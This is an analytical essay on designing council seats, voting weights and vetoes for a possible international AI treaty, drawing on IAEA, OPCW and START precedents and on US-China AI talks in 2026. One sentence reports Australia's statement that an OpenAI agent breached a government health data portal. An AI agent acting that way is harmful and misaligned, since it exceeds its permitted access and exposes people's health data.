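# Seats, votes and vetoes in an international AI agreement: representing all regions while giving leading AI states extra power

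## Why an AI agreement has to give some states more power than others

In an international AI agreement, governments agree to limit or supervise the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), and each has some way to check that the others comply. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged that many risks from AI are international and call for cooperation. Governments have not yet followed this with a treaty that has inspectors and a budget. If they do, they will have to settle which states get seats, how many votes each has, and whether any one state can block a decision.

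The ability to build the most advanced AI systems lies mainly in two countries, but the effects reach everyone. This makes it difficult to give all states equal votes, which would be the simplest arrangement. A *leading AI state* is one that an agreement gives extra power because of its AI capability. On almost any measure, the current candidates are the United States and China.

### How a treaty body takes a decision

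*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five security agreements on technologies with both civil and military uses. Two of them created large organisations with inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear programmes into weapons programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

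The IAEA and the OPCW have the same three organs. Every member state sits in the *plenary*, usually with one vote. In 2024 the IAEA had 178 members and the OPCW had 193. The plenary meets only about once a year, so a smaller *council* makes decisions between meetings. The IAEA's council, the Board of Governors, has 35 members, and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41. The *secretariat* is the permanent staff, led by a director-general, and carries out inspections.

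An OPCW member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection that the accused state may not refuse. The director-general notifies the council and the accused state, and picks the inspectors. The council then has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority. If all 41 members vote, that means 31 votes, so 11 states are enough to prevent a cancellation. If a state fails to correct a violation, the plenary can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take the case to the UN Security Council. The plenary suspended Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021, after Syria had continued to use chemical weapons and obstructed the investigations.

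At the IAEA, more depends on the council. Inspectors' findings go to the Board, which decides whether to report a state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran. The Board also chooses the director-general by a two-thirds majority, and the plenary then approves the choice. Neither organisation can impose sanctions itself, but a strong position on the council gives a state influence over who gets inspected, who runs the staff and which cases go further.

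### Presence, weight and the power to block

A treaty can favour a leading state in three ways, and negotiators and commentators often run them together.

*Guaranteed presence* means a reserved seat on the council, which a state holds because the treaty names that state or because the state meets a stated criterion. Other members have to win elected seats, which the plenary fills for a fixed term, usually region by region. A state with a reserved seat receives the documents and briefings, and can seek changes to a draft before anyone votes on it. It also avoids the risk of losing an election, which can happen even to large states. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council when it stood for re-election.

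*Extra weight* means a state casts more votes than others. *Blocking power* means it can stop a decision that otherwise has enough support. A state that can do this alone has a veto.

An invented example shows how much these differ. A council has 20 members, two of them leading AI states, and a decision needs two-thirds of all votes.

| Rule for the two leading states | Votes needed | One of them objects | Both object | Support they need from the other 18 when both are in favour |
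|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat, one vote each | 14 of 20 | Decision can still pass | Decision can still pass | 12 |
| Reserved seat, five votes each | 19 of 28 | Decision can still pass | Decision fails | 9 |
| Reserved seat, one vote each and a veto | 14 of 20 | Decision fails | Decision fails | 12 |

With reserved seats alone, the two leading states can lose every vote. If each has five votes, together they need the support of only half of the other 18 members to pass a proposal. They can also block a proposal together, because the other 18 fall one vote short of the threshold, but neither can block one alone. A veto lets each of them block any decision it opposes, but doesn't help it pass the ones it wants.

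So the right advantage depends on what a government is worried about. One that fears foreign inspectors in its companies' laboratories will care most about blocking decisions. One that wants the organisation to act against a third country gets little from a veto and a good deal from extra votes. The example also shows that weighted votes combined with a high threshold can give a state blocking power even if the word "veto" appears nowhere in the treaty.

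A consensus rule gives every member blocking power, not only the strong ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, makes all its decisions by consensus. Russia has used its position to impede updates to the control lists, and other members have responded by adopting their own controls outside the arrangement. They cannot realistically expel Russia, because the arrangement has no formal expulsion procedure and any decision would require consensus.

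### The design problem

Wasil and colleagues suggested that a broad AI agreement could try to secure global representation while preserving "permanent seats or extra decision-making power for nations that lead in AI expertise". They offered this as a lesson from the nuclear and chemical cases, and left the design of such a structure to future work. Their wording would allow either a permanent seat with one vote or a veto over every inspection, and these would produce very different organisations.

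The case for some such compromise rests on four premises, which do not all have equally good support.

The least controversial reason is that a limit on training the most capable models does nothing if the countries whose companies train them stay outside the agreement. Wasil and colleagues called the United States and China the world's two leading AI powers in 2024, and people close to US policy still describe them that way, although the distance between the two depends on what one compares. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said in a panel discussion that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported his remarks after the September 2026 summit between the two countries. The gap seems wider in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott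 Bessent said in November that China, which is trying to build its own range of AI chips, was "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was defending his own government's export controls, so his estimate deserves some caution, and neither he nor McGuire gave a figure. Neither comparison shows how far other countries are behind the two leaders, which will vary depending on whether one measures computing power, models or something else.

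The argument also assumes that the leading states would refuse to join as equals, which the evidence suggests but does not prove. President Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The United States also rejected a proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 and left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. This record suggests that it would be hard to persuade the United States to join an organisation in which a majority of some 190 governments could send inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories.

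An agreement among the leading AI states alone would also miss AI activity on other states' territory, which can be substantial. Chinese organisations have been able to rent computing capacity in data centres abroad without buying the restricted processors themselves, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department added rules against the practice. Inspectors would need the host country's consent to find out what such a data centre was doing.

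The last premise is that states outside the leading group will not consent to rules over which they have no say. These states already bear some of the risk. Australia has said that an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) from the American company OpenAI breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. A government in that position has an obvious claim to a voice in the rules, but other benefits might also help win its consent. The IAEA and the OPCW, for example, also offer their members help with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry.

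The premises support giving leading states some advantage, but not necessarily a large one. The premise most open to question is that these states would refuse to join without extra power. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties and works through conferences of all of them, with no council on which powerful states could hold reserved seats, and the great powers still joined. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while it was a party. One plausible reading is that powerful states accept equality where the organisation can do little to them, and ask for more influence as its powers grow. The OPCW doesn't fit this reading neatly, because it has intrusive inspections but gives states with advanced chemical industries only reserved places on its council, without a veto. If that was enough for chemicals, negotiators should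 at least ask why AI would need more.

The states that would receive blocking power are also the ones whose behaviour the agreement most needs to restrain, and they could use it to protect themselves or their friends. After the OPCW had done what it could about chemical weapons in Syria, Russian vetoes in the Security Council helped leave the case largely unresolved. A veto over findings of cheating is therefore a very different concession from a veto over the budget, even if each helps persuade a leading state to sign.

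### A treaty between two

The United States and China could avoid most of these questions by leaving everyone else out. They could follow the model of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The original treaty, START I, set up a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides. It met in confidence several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Both sides had to agree to every resolution and every interpretation of the treaty. New START, which replaced the earlier arrangements in 2011, gave the same work to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which also needed both sides to agree.

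An agreement with two members doesn't need a plenary, elections or extra votes, because each side is always present and can block decisions. For a long time this worked, and the two governments settled their disputes over START I through the commission and diplomatic channels. Under New START, however, the Bilateral Consultative Commission stopped meeting after October 2021, and in August 2022 Russia halted inspections on its territory. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could properly confirm that the other was doing so. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues expected the treaty to expire in 2026 unless talks resumed.

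They concluded that bilateral agreements can avoid the gridlock of large consensus bodies but may break down when relations between the parties do. This perhaps overstates the advantage of bilateral agreements, since each party has a veto and can deadlock a joint commission just as completely by refusing to attend. A larger organisation also has staff and other members who can keep working while two governments are not speaking to each other.

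A two-party treaty has a further weakness for AI, because what it needs to cover can spread beyond the two parties. START dealt with weapons that two governments owned and could count. Private companies build AI systems, the hardware may be in a third country, and other states may later become able to build dangerous systems. A bilateral agreement could still be a useful start, since two governments can agree much faster than 190. They could write rules for themselves first and bring in other states afterwards, but they would then be asking those states to accept terms they had no part in drafting.

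### Where the diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments have started with two states, at least on this track; wider efforts, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN's AI bodies, run separately. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two official texts together. They match closely, except that the American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and schedules the next exchange "by" November,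 where the Chinese text has "in" November. Neither text provides for inspections, joint decisions or the participation of other states.

Earlier in September, two outside experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals that went further, drawn from a long-running US-Chinese expert dialogue. Sisson proposed that only humans have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. It also gave a reason to doubt hotlines, which is that Chinese officials did not answer American calls over the "spy balloon" incident in February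 2023.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new rules on remote access to chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called there for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

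Two further results came out only in American statements after the meeting. Trump, who had previously resisted regulation, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

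McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Even the incident channel still needs much work. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Either can refuse to agree on that threshold, as in the START commissions.

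## Seats for the most technically advanced states: the IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA has reserved seats on its Board of Governors for technically advanced states since 1957, so it is a natural place to look for a model of the permanent seats that Wasil and colleagues suggested for AI. Article VI of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets a test of nuclear capability. The United States, Russia and China hold seats because the Board finds every year that they pass this test, not because the article names them. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct how governments arrived at this arrangement and why they have struggled to change it.

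### How the Board fills its 35 seats

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". Source materials are raw nuclear materials, chiefly natural uranium. If any of eight listed geographic areas has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member in that area.

This currently produces 13 designated seats. The Board has not stated since 1957 which designated states belong to the top group, but the current membership fits only one pattern well: ten states from five areas, plus one each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific. The Statute fixes the size of the top group at ten, but the total number of designated seats depends on which areas those ten states come from. If a Latin American state replaced a European one in the top group, there would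 be 12 designated seats.

The plenary elects the other 22 members, 11 each year, for two-year terms. An elected member cannot stand again immediately. The Statute assigns 20 of the elected seats to particular areas. Of the remaining two, one goes to the Far East, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. The other goes to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

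| Area | Designated members | Elected seats fixed by the Statute | Elected members, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 | None |
| Latin America | Brazil until September 2026, then probably Argentina | 5 | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
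| Africa | South Africa | 4 | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 | Philippines |

The names of the elected states come from Marica's *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010* (2025) and Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*. The designated states are the members of the 2025–26 Board that remain after removing the elected ones. *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board*, from Energy News Africa, lists most of that Board.

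Brazil held Latin America's designated seat until the plenary gave it an elected one in September 2026. The designated seat has presumably passed to Argentina, whose elected term had just ended. The two have swapped seats before. Mayhew lists Brazil as designated and Argentina as elected in 1957, the reverse in 1963, and the original order again in 1973. The regional lead in nuclear technology is unlikely to have changed hands each time, so the two governments probably take turns and the Board accepts this.

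### One vote each

Every Board member has one vote. Under Article VI, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the budget requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and other questions require a simple majority. The Board can add subjects to the two-thirds list by simple majority. Choosing a director-general also requires two-thirds. The Board can act only if at least two-thirds of its members, 24 of 35, attend.

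Designation guarantees a state a seat but gives it no extra voting weight and no veto, so the American vote counts as much as Togo's. If all 35 members vote, a simple majority is 18, so the 13 designated states would need five elected states to pass a proposal, while the 22 elected states could pass one alone. A budget decision would need 24 votes, so any 12 states could block it. The designated states could do so by voting together, but they seldom would, because the group includes the United States, Russia and China.

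A designated seat is still valuable because its holder, unlike elected members, never has to wait for another turn on the Board. When Pakistan pressed for more elected seats in 1977, it calculated that states in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between turns, compared with under six in the other areas. American diplomats acknowledged in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members", and Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" that most countries can never join. Iran has a point, since the sitting Board chooses the designated members of the next one.

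### The states that wrote the test

The United States drafted the first version of the Statute with seven other governments. It sent the draft to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and to 84 governments in August. The proposed Board had 16 seats, and the plenary would have elected only six of them. Of the other ten, five were for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five were for other principal producers and contributors.

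Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect to hear these objections again. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. India's delegate warned that a Board controlled by the industrial countries would recreate "a colonial situation". Many governments wanted the plenary to rank above the Board.

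Twelve states met in Washington in 1956 to settle the text of the Statute and agreed on a Board of 23 seats, 13 of them designated. Five went to the most advanced members overall, which in 1957 were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five more went to the most advanced member in each region not represented by the first five: Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa. The last three designated seats were for suppliers. Two rotated among four uranium producers named in the Statute (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and one went to a provider of technical assistance, at first Sweden.

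The states that negotiated the formula benefited from it. Eleven of the twelve states in the Washington group received designated seats on the first Board. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of the four named producers and so could expect its turn. The twelve sat, with six others, on the commission that made the first designations. Most of them did lead in nuclear technology or uranium, so their success doesn't show that the test was a sham. But negotiators can choose a criterion that sounds objective while knowing who will meet it.

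Belgium's delegate argued that uranium producers should have seats as of right because there would be no agency without their uranium. A country that makes advanced AI chips could make a similar argument today. An amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished the uranium producers' seats, and uranium production now counts only as one part of the test for the most advanced states. In 1977, Niger called it absurd that the regions with the principal uranium producers should struggle to be heard on the Board.

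### Adding seats, and adding China

The plenary has approved four amendments to the Board's composition, three of which are in force. The balance between designated and elected members has changed over time.

| Composition | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
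| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

The 1963 amendment specified how many seats Africa and the Middle East would have, as African governments had originally asked. The original text left three elected seats unassigned, and by South Africa's account the Washington negotiators had an unwritten understanding that one would go to that area. The plenary did not honor this in the first election, when it chose Egypt for the area's regular seat but passed over Morocco for an unassigned one. In 1961 the plenary approved the amendment, which added two elected seats, largely to improve African and Middle Eastern representation, but at the same session it again elected no African state. It elected none in 1962 either, and Ghana and Tunisia attended the Board as observers without votes until the amendment took effect.

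The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the IAEA far more to inspect and prompted a second enlargement of the Board. Some governments wanted to replace the test of technical advancement. Pakistan proposed permanent seats for the states with nuclear weapons, and Belgium wanted to count installed nuclear power capacity and fuel-cycle activity. The plenary instead kept the old wording and raised the top group from five to nine, by 54 votes to nine with 13 abstentions. Poland had objected that Western Europe would gain two more permanent seats, and West Germany and Italy did join France and Britain among the designated members.

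From 1977 onwards, African and Asian states campaigned without success for more elected seats. The People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984, while that campaign was deadlocked. The Board unanimously recommended a further designated seat for China without discussion, and the plenary adopted the amendment the same year. This expanded the group of most technically advanced states from nine to ten. The amendment entered into force only in 1990, but Mayhew records that China has held a designated seat since 1984.

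China's entry was easy partly because nobody had to leave. If the top group had stayed at nine, the Board would have had to tell a sitting member that it no longer qualified. An AI agreement that begins with two leading states may well face the same choice when a third catches up, and enlarging the group will probably be easier. But that would increase the number of reserved seats while the states outside the group keep waiting for theirs.

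### A technical test in political hands

The Statute does not define "most advanced", and no outside body reviews the Board's choice. This allowed the Board in 1977 to name Egypt as the most advanced state in Africa, a choice that the test could hardly justify. Egypt had little more than a small research reactor, while South Africa mined uranium, ran a pilot enrichment plant and was building two power reactors. South Africa had held Africa's designated seat since the first Board, but it was governed under apartheid, and a majority of the Board refused to designate it again.

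The Board did this by answering the annual question differently, which required neither amending the Statute nor expelling South Africa. After apartheid ended, the African regional group readmitted South Africa, which now holds the designated seat again. The episode suggests that a seat awarded under a criterion is less secure than a permanent seat for a named state. A leading AI state would have to trust the majority of whichever body applied the criterion.

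How far a majority could go is less certain. South Africa held a regional seat, so the Board had only to prefer another African country. To remove Russia, the Board would have to identify ten states more advanced in nuclear technology, and then another Eastern European state more advanced than Russia, which it could not credibly do. In June 2026, in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU called it unacceptable that a designated member was violating another member's territory, but acknowledged that the designations rested on Article VI and took note of them. European governments also have an interest in keeping the test, since four of them hold seats under it.

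Attempts to make the test more exact have failed. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts broadly agreed on which indicators of technical advancement to use but not on how much each should count, and the Board still relies on its own judgement.

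### The 1999 amendment

The plenary approved the enlargement to 43 members in October 1999, after 22 years of talks. Developing countries had pushed hardest for it, but five of the eight new seats would be designated and three elected. More than 25 years later, the amendment is still not in force.

Two-thirds of the IAEA's members have to accept the amendment, and by July 2025 only 68 had done so, out of the 120 then needed. The number needed rises as states join, and was 96 in 2007. allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* put the membership at 182 in September 2026, which makes the requirement 122. Only eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, about one a year, the remaining 54 acceptances would take until about 2080, even if no more states joined.

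The second condition may be even harder to meet. The Board has to adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the plenary has to confirm it, each by 90% of those present and voting. If all 35 Board members vote, four can defeat the list. The main difficulty is where to place Israel. Arab governments have refused to have it in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace, and in 1999 they obtained the 90% threshold and a rule that any later change needs consensus in the areas it affects. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even its existence would be too sensitive to admit, and others said there were several drafts.

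Without a list, the regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state that belongs to no group cannot win an elected seat. There were 17 such states in 2023, and 12 remained in 2026. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium miner, tried for some 30 years to join a group. The Far East group admitted it only after it announced in 2025 that it would stand against the Philippines for that group's seat. Regional election can shut out states as effectively as a test of technology does, even though it can seem fairer, and the excluded states can do less about it.

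### The Board at work: Iran

The table lists six of the Board's votes in the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. They show how much influence a designated seat gives an outnumbered state.

| Date | For–against–abstained | What the Board did | Russia and China | Others against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations | Abstained | Venezuela |
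| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | In favour | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Called for access to two sites | Against | None |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in non-compliance again | Against | Burkina Faso |
| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Demanded data on enriched uranium and access to verify it | Against | Niger |
| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Against | Niger |

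For a year before the June 2026 resolution, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then refused inspectors access to the damaged facilities. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described the September referral as a response to Iran's continued refusal. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* noted that the referral was the first in 20 years.

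Russia and China opposed four of the resolutions in the table, and the Board adopted all four even though both states are designated members. This is strong evidence that Article VI gives its leading states no veto. Both could still veto sanctions in the Security Council.

The designated states also do not act as a group. The United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted both resolutions in 2026, while Russia and China voted against them. South Africa, another designated member, abstained in 2005 and 2006. The elected members therefore settle the outcome. In September 2026, 26 states voted for or against the resolution, so it needed 14 votes to pass. It received 23, and at least 12 of these came from elected members, because at most 11 designated states can have voted in favour. Those 11 votes would not have been enough without support from elected members.

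A state can also make its case without a seat. Iran was not on the Board in 2026 and had no vote, but its ambassador addressed the September meeting. In November Iran joined Russia and China in a statement at the Board that made full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats. Al-Manar, which published the statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, is a Lebanese broadcaster aligned with Iran, but its account matches the position the three governments had already taken in September.

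How the Board counts votes matters as much here as who sits on it. Abstentions are left out of the total, so a resolution can pass without the support of a large part of the Board. In June 2025 the 19 votes in favour were just over half of the 35 members. Because so few states voted against, all six resolutions would also have passed under a two-thirds threshold of those voting. A threshold of two-thirds of all members would have required 24 votes, and the referral of September 2026 would have failed by one.

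## Seats for large industries within each region: the OPCW and similar councils

Russia has kept its designated seat on the IAEA's Board throughout its full-scale war against Ukraine. At the OPCW, which also reserves council seats for technically strong states, Russia has lost four elections in a row, the latest on 24 November 2026. The IAEA's Board considers capability first and region second, while the OPCW starts with region. Each region has a fixed number of OPCW council seats, its members judge which of them have the largest chemical industries, and the plenary elects the whole council.

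### Forty-one seats in five regions

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives 40 of the Executive Council's 41 seats to five regions, and the last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, it reserves some seats for the members with "the most significant national chemical industry".

| Region | Member states | Council seats | Of these, industry seats | Members per seat |
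|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Asia | 56 | 9 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Western Europe and other states | 29 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Asia or Latin America, in rotation | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total | 193 | 41 | 16 | 4.7 |

The membership figures come from the Philippines (2025), which spoke for the Asian group at that year's plenary. The "other states" in the Western group include the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

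Industry seats make up 39% of the council, close to the 37% of IAEA Board seats that go to designated members. As at the IAEA, every council member has one vote. But substantive decisions at the OPCW need the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Any 14 members can therefore block a decision by withholding their support. The 16 members in industry seats could do this together, but they include both the United States and China, so they will rarely want to.

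### Who decides which industries count

Each regional group applies the test to its own members, using "internationally reported and published data". The Convention does not specify which data, so a group can choose to rank its members by sales, output, exports or number of plants, and these rankings might differ. The group must also consider "other regional factors", which the Convention leaves undefined. The states with the largest industries get these seats only "as a rule". Under these terms, a large chemical industry gives a state a strong argument for a seat but does not guarantee it one.

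The argument seems to hold for the Western group. The OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session* (2024) lists France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States as the five Western members elected that year. It does not identify which members hold industry seats, but the group's quota of industry seats is also five. The group's other five seats are filled in alternate years and change hands more often. Belgium, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand and Spain won them in 2023, and only Spain was re-elected in 2025.

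The Convention refers to a "principle of rotation" but, unlike the IAEA Statute, does not stop a member from serving two terms in a row. Large industrial states can therefore stay on the council without permanent seats, and so can small states if their regional group agrees. In both 2023 and 2025, Africa put forward Algeria, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, and Latin America put forward Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala, the last two presumably for reasons other than the strength of their chemical industries.

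### How Russia lost its seat

Most OPCW elections are uncontested. Each regional group usually proposes as many candidates as it has vacancies and the plenary approves them, according to CBW Events, which chronicles the organisation's conferences. If a group cannot agree, all member states vote, as they did in 2019 when six Latin American states stood for four places.

Eastern Europe has needed a vote every year since 2023.

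| Plenary | Seats to fill | Elected | Not elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Poland (123 votes), Lithuania, Ukraine | Russia (65) |
| 2024 | 2 | Czech Republic (128), North Macedonia (86) | Russia (56) |
| 2025 | 3 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | Russia (51), Armenia |
| 2026 | 2 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | Russia (46) |

The OPCW's official records list the candidates and winners but give no vote counts. Most of the counts here come from TASS, the Russian state news agency, in *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* and the earlier *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Poland's count for 2023 is from the Polish government's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023), and Ukraine's for 2025 is from Krychkovska (2025), *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.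 Interfax-Ukraine, on the other side of the war, reports the same figures as TASS for 2026 in *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

In 2023, Russia failed to win election to the council for the first time. It came last of the four candidates, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023), so the one extra vote that TASS says it needed to reach the required 66 would probably not have won it a seat.

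Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, and so the best claim to the region's one industry seat. That claim did not help it in the 2023 election, because the plenary voted on all the vacancies together, not on the industry seat separately. The words "as a rule" also left members free to put other considerations first. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the defeat to Russia's aggression against Ukraine and its violations of the Convention. The ballot is secret, so governments' reasons cannot be confirmed, but Russia's support has fallen at every election since.

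In 2025, by contrast, the plenary elected Iran by acclamation after the Asian group put forward only as many candidates as it had vacancies. The United States objected to Iran's election and dissociated itself from the consensus (OPCW, 2025). So far, the backing of a united regional group has done more to secure a state's election than a large chemical industry has.

That protection may be weakening. In TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*, Russia's deputy envoy, Azar Dzhioev, complained that any member could now demand a vote to reject a regional nominee it dislikes. He also said council members had openly discussed blocking candidates from other regions. Dzhioev had an interest in making this argument the day after his country lost. But the Convention gives the plenary the final choice, and the tradition of approving regional lists depends on other members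 not objecting.

### The dispute over the ballot

Russia also blames the voting procedure. The OPCW throws out any ballot that marks fewer names than there are seats to fill, a practice that South Africa traced to 2017. With two seats and three candidates, a government that wants only Russia must also vote for one of Russia's rivals. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's permanent representative, called this an "unfair voting formula" in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*.

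Judging by the vote counts, this practice appears not to have decided either of the elections with two seats to fill. In 2026 the three candidates received 274 votes in total, or 137 valid ballots with two names each. Russia was on 46 of these, so the other 91 must have named both Poland and Estonia. Even if all of Russia's supporters had voted for Russia alone, each rival would still have had at least 91 votes. By the same calculation, each rival would have had at least 79 votes in 2024, against Russia's 56. The practice could change the result of a closer election.

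South Africa told the 2024 plenary that it was "agnostic" about who won and objected on principle. It could find no decision adopting the practice, and argued that the written rules invalidate only ballots with too many names. The plenary sent the question to a working group, which could not agree on a recommendation because of "strong divergence of views". In 2025 the plenary gave the group another year. A government deciding whether to accept an elected seat in an AI agreement would want details such as which ballots are valid to be settled beforehand.

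Tarabrin also claimed that states with the same military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the council. Just over a third is enough to block a decision. However, NATO members held only 12 of the 41 seats in November 2026, and Poland and Estonia will replace two other NATO members. Adding Australia, Japan and South Korea, American allies outside NATO, brings the total to 15. His claim therefore depends on a broad definition of the bloc and on those states voting together.

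### Regional shares that are hard to change

Fixing the number of seats per region avoids an annual argument about how to divide them, but the shares can become outdated. The Asian group has nearly twice as many members as the Western group but one seat fewer, not counting the rotating seat. Its four industry seats date from negotiations that ended in 1992, before China became the world's largest chemical producer.

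The Philippines therefore invoked a clause that lets the plenary review the council's composition if a majority of the council requests it. A majority is 21 members, and Asia and Africa together have at least 18. In November 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry also called for the OPCW's governing organs to better reflect equitable geographical representation. A year later, Russia asked members for their votes and said in the same speech that it was ready to discuss the Asian group's request, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*.

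The clause applies only after members have fully met their obligations to destroy chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, and the plenary then treated the destruction of all declared stockpiles as complete (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2023). A government that opposes new seats could point to Syria, where the council was still arranging the destruction of possible remnants in October 2025.

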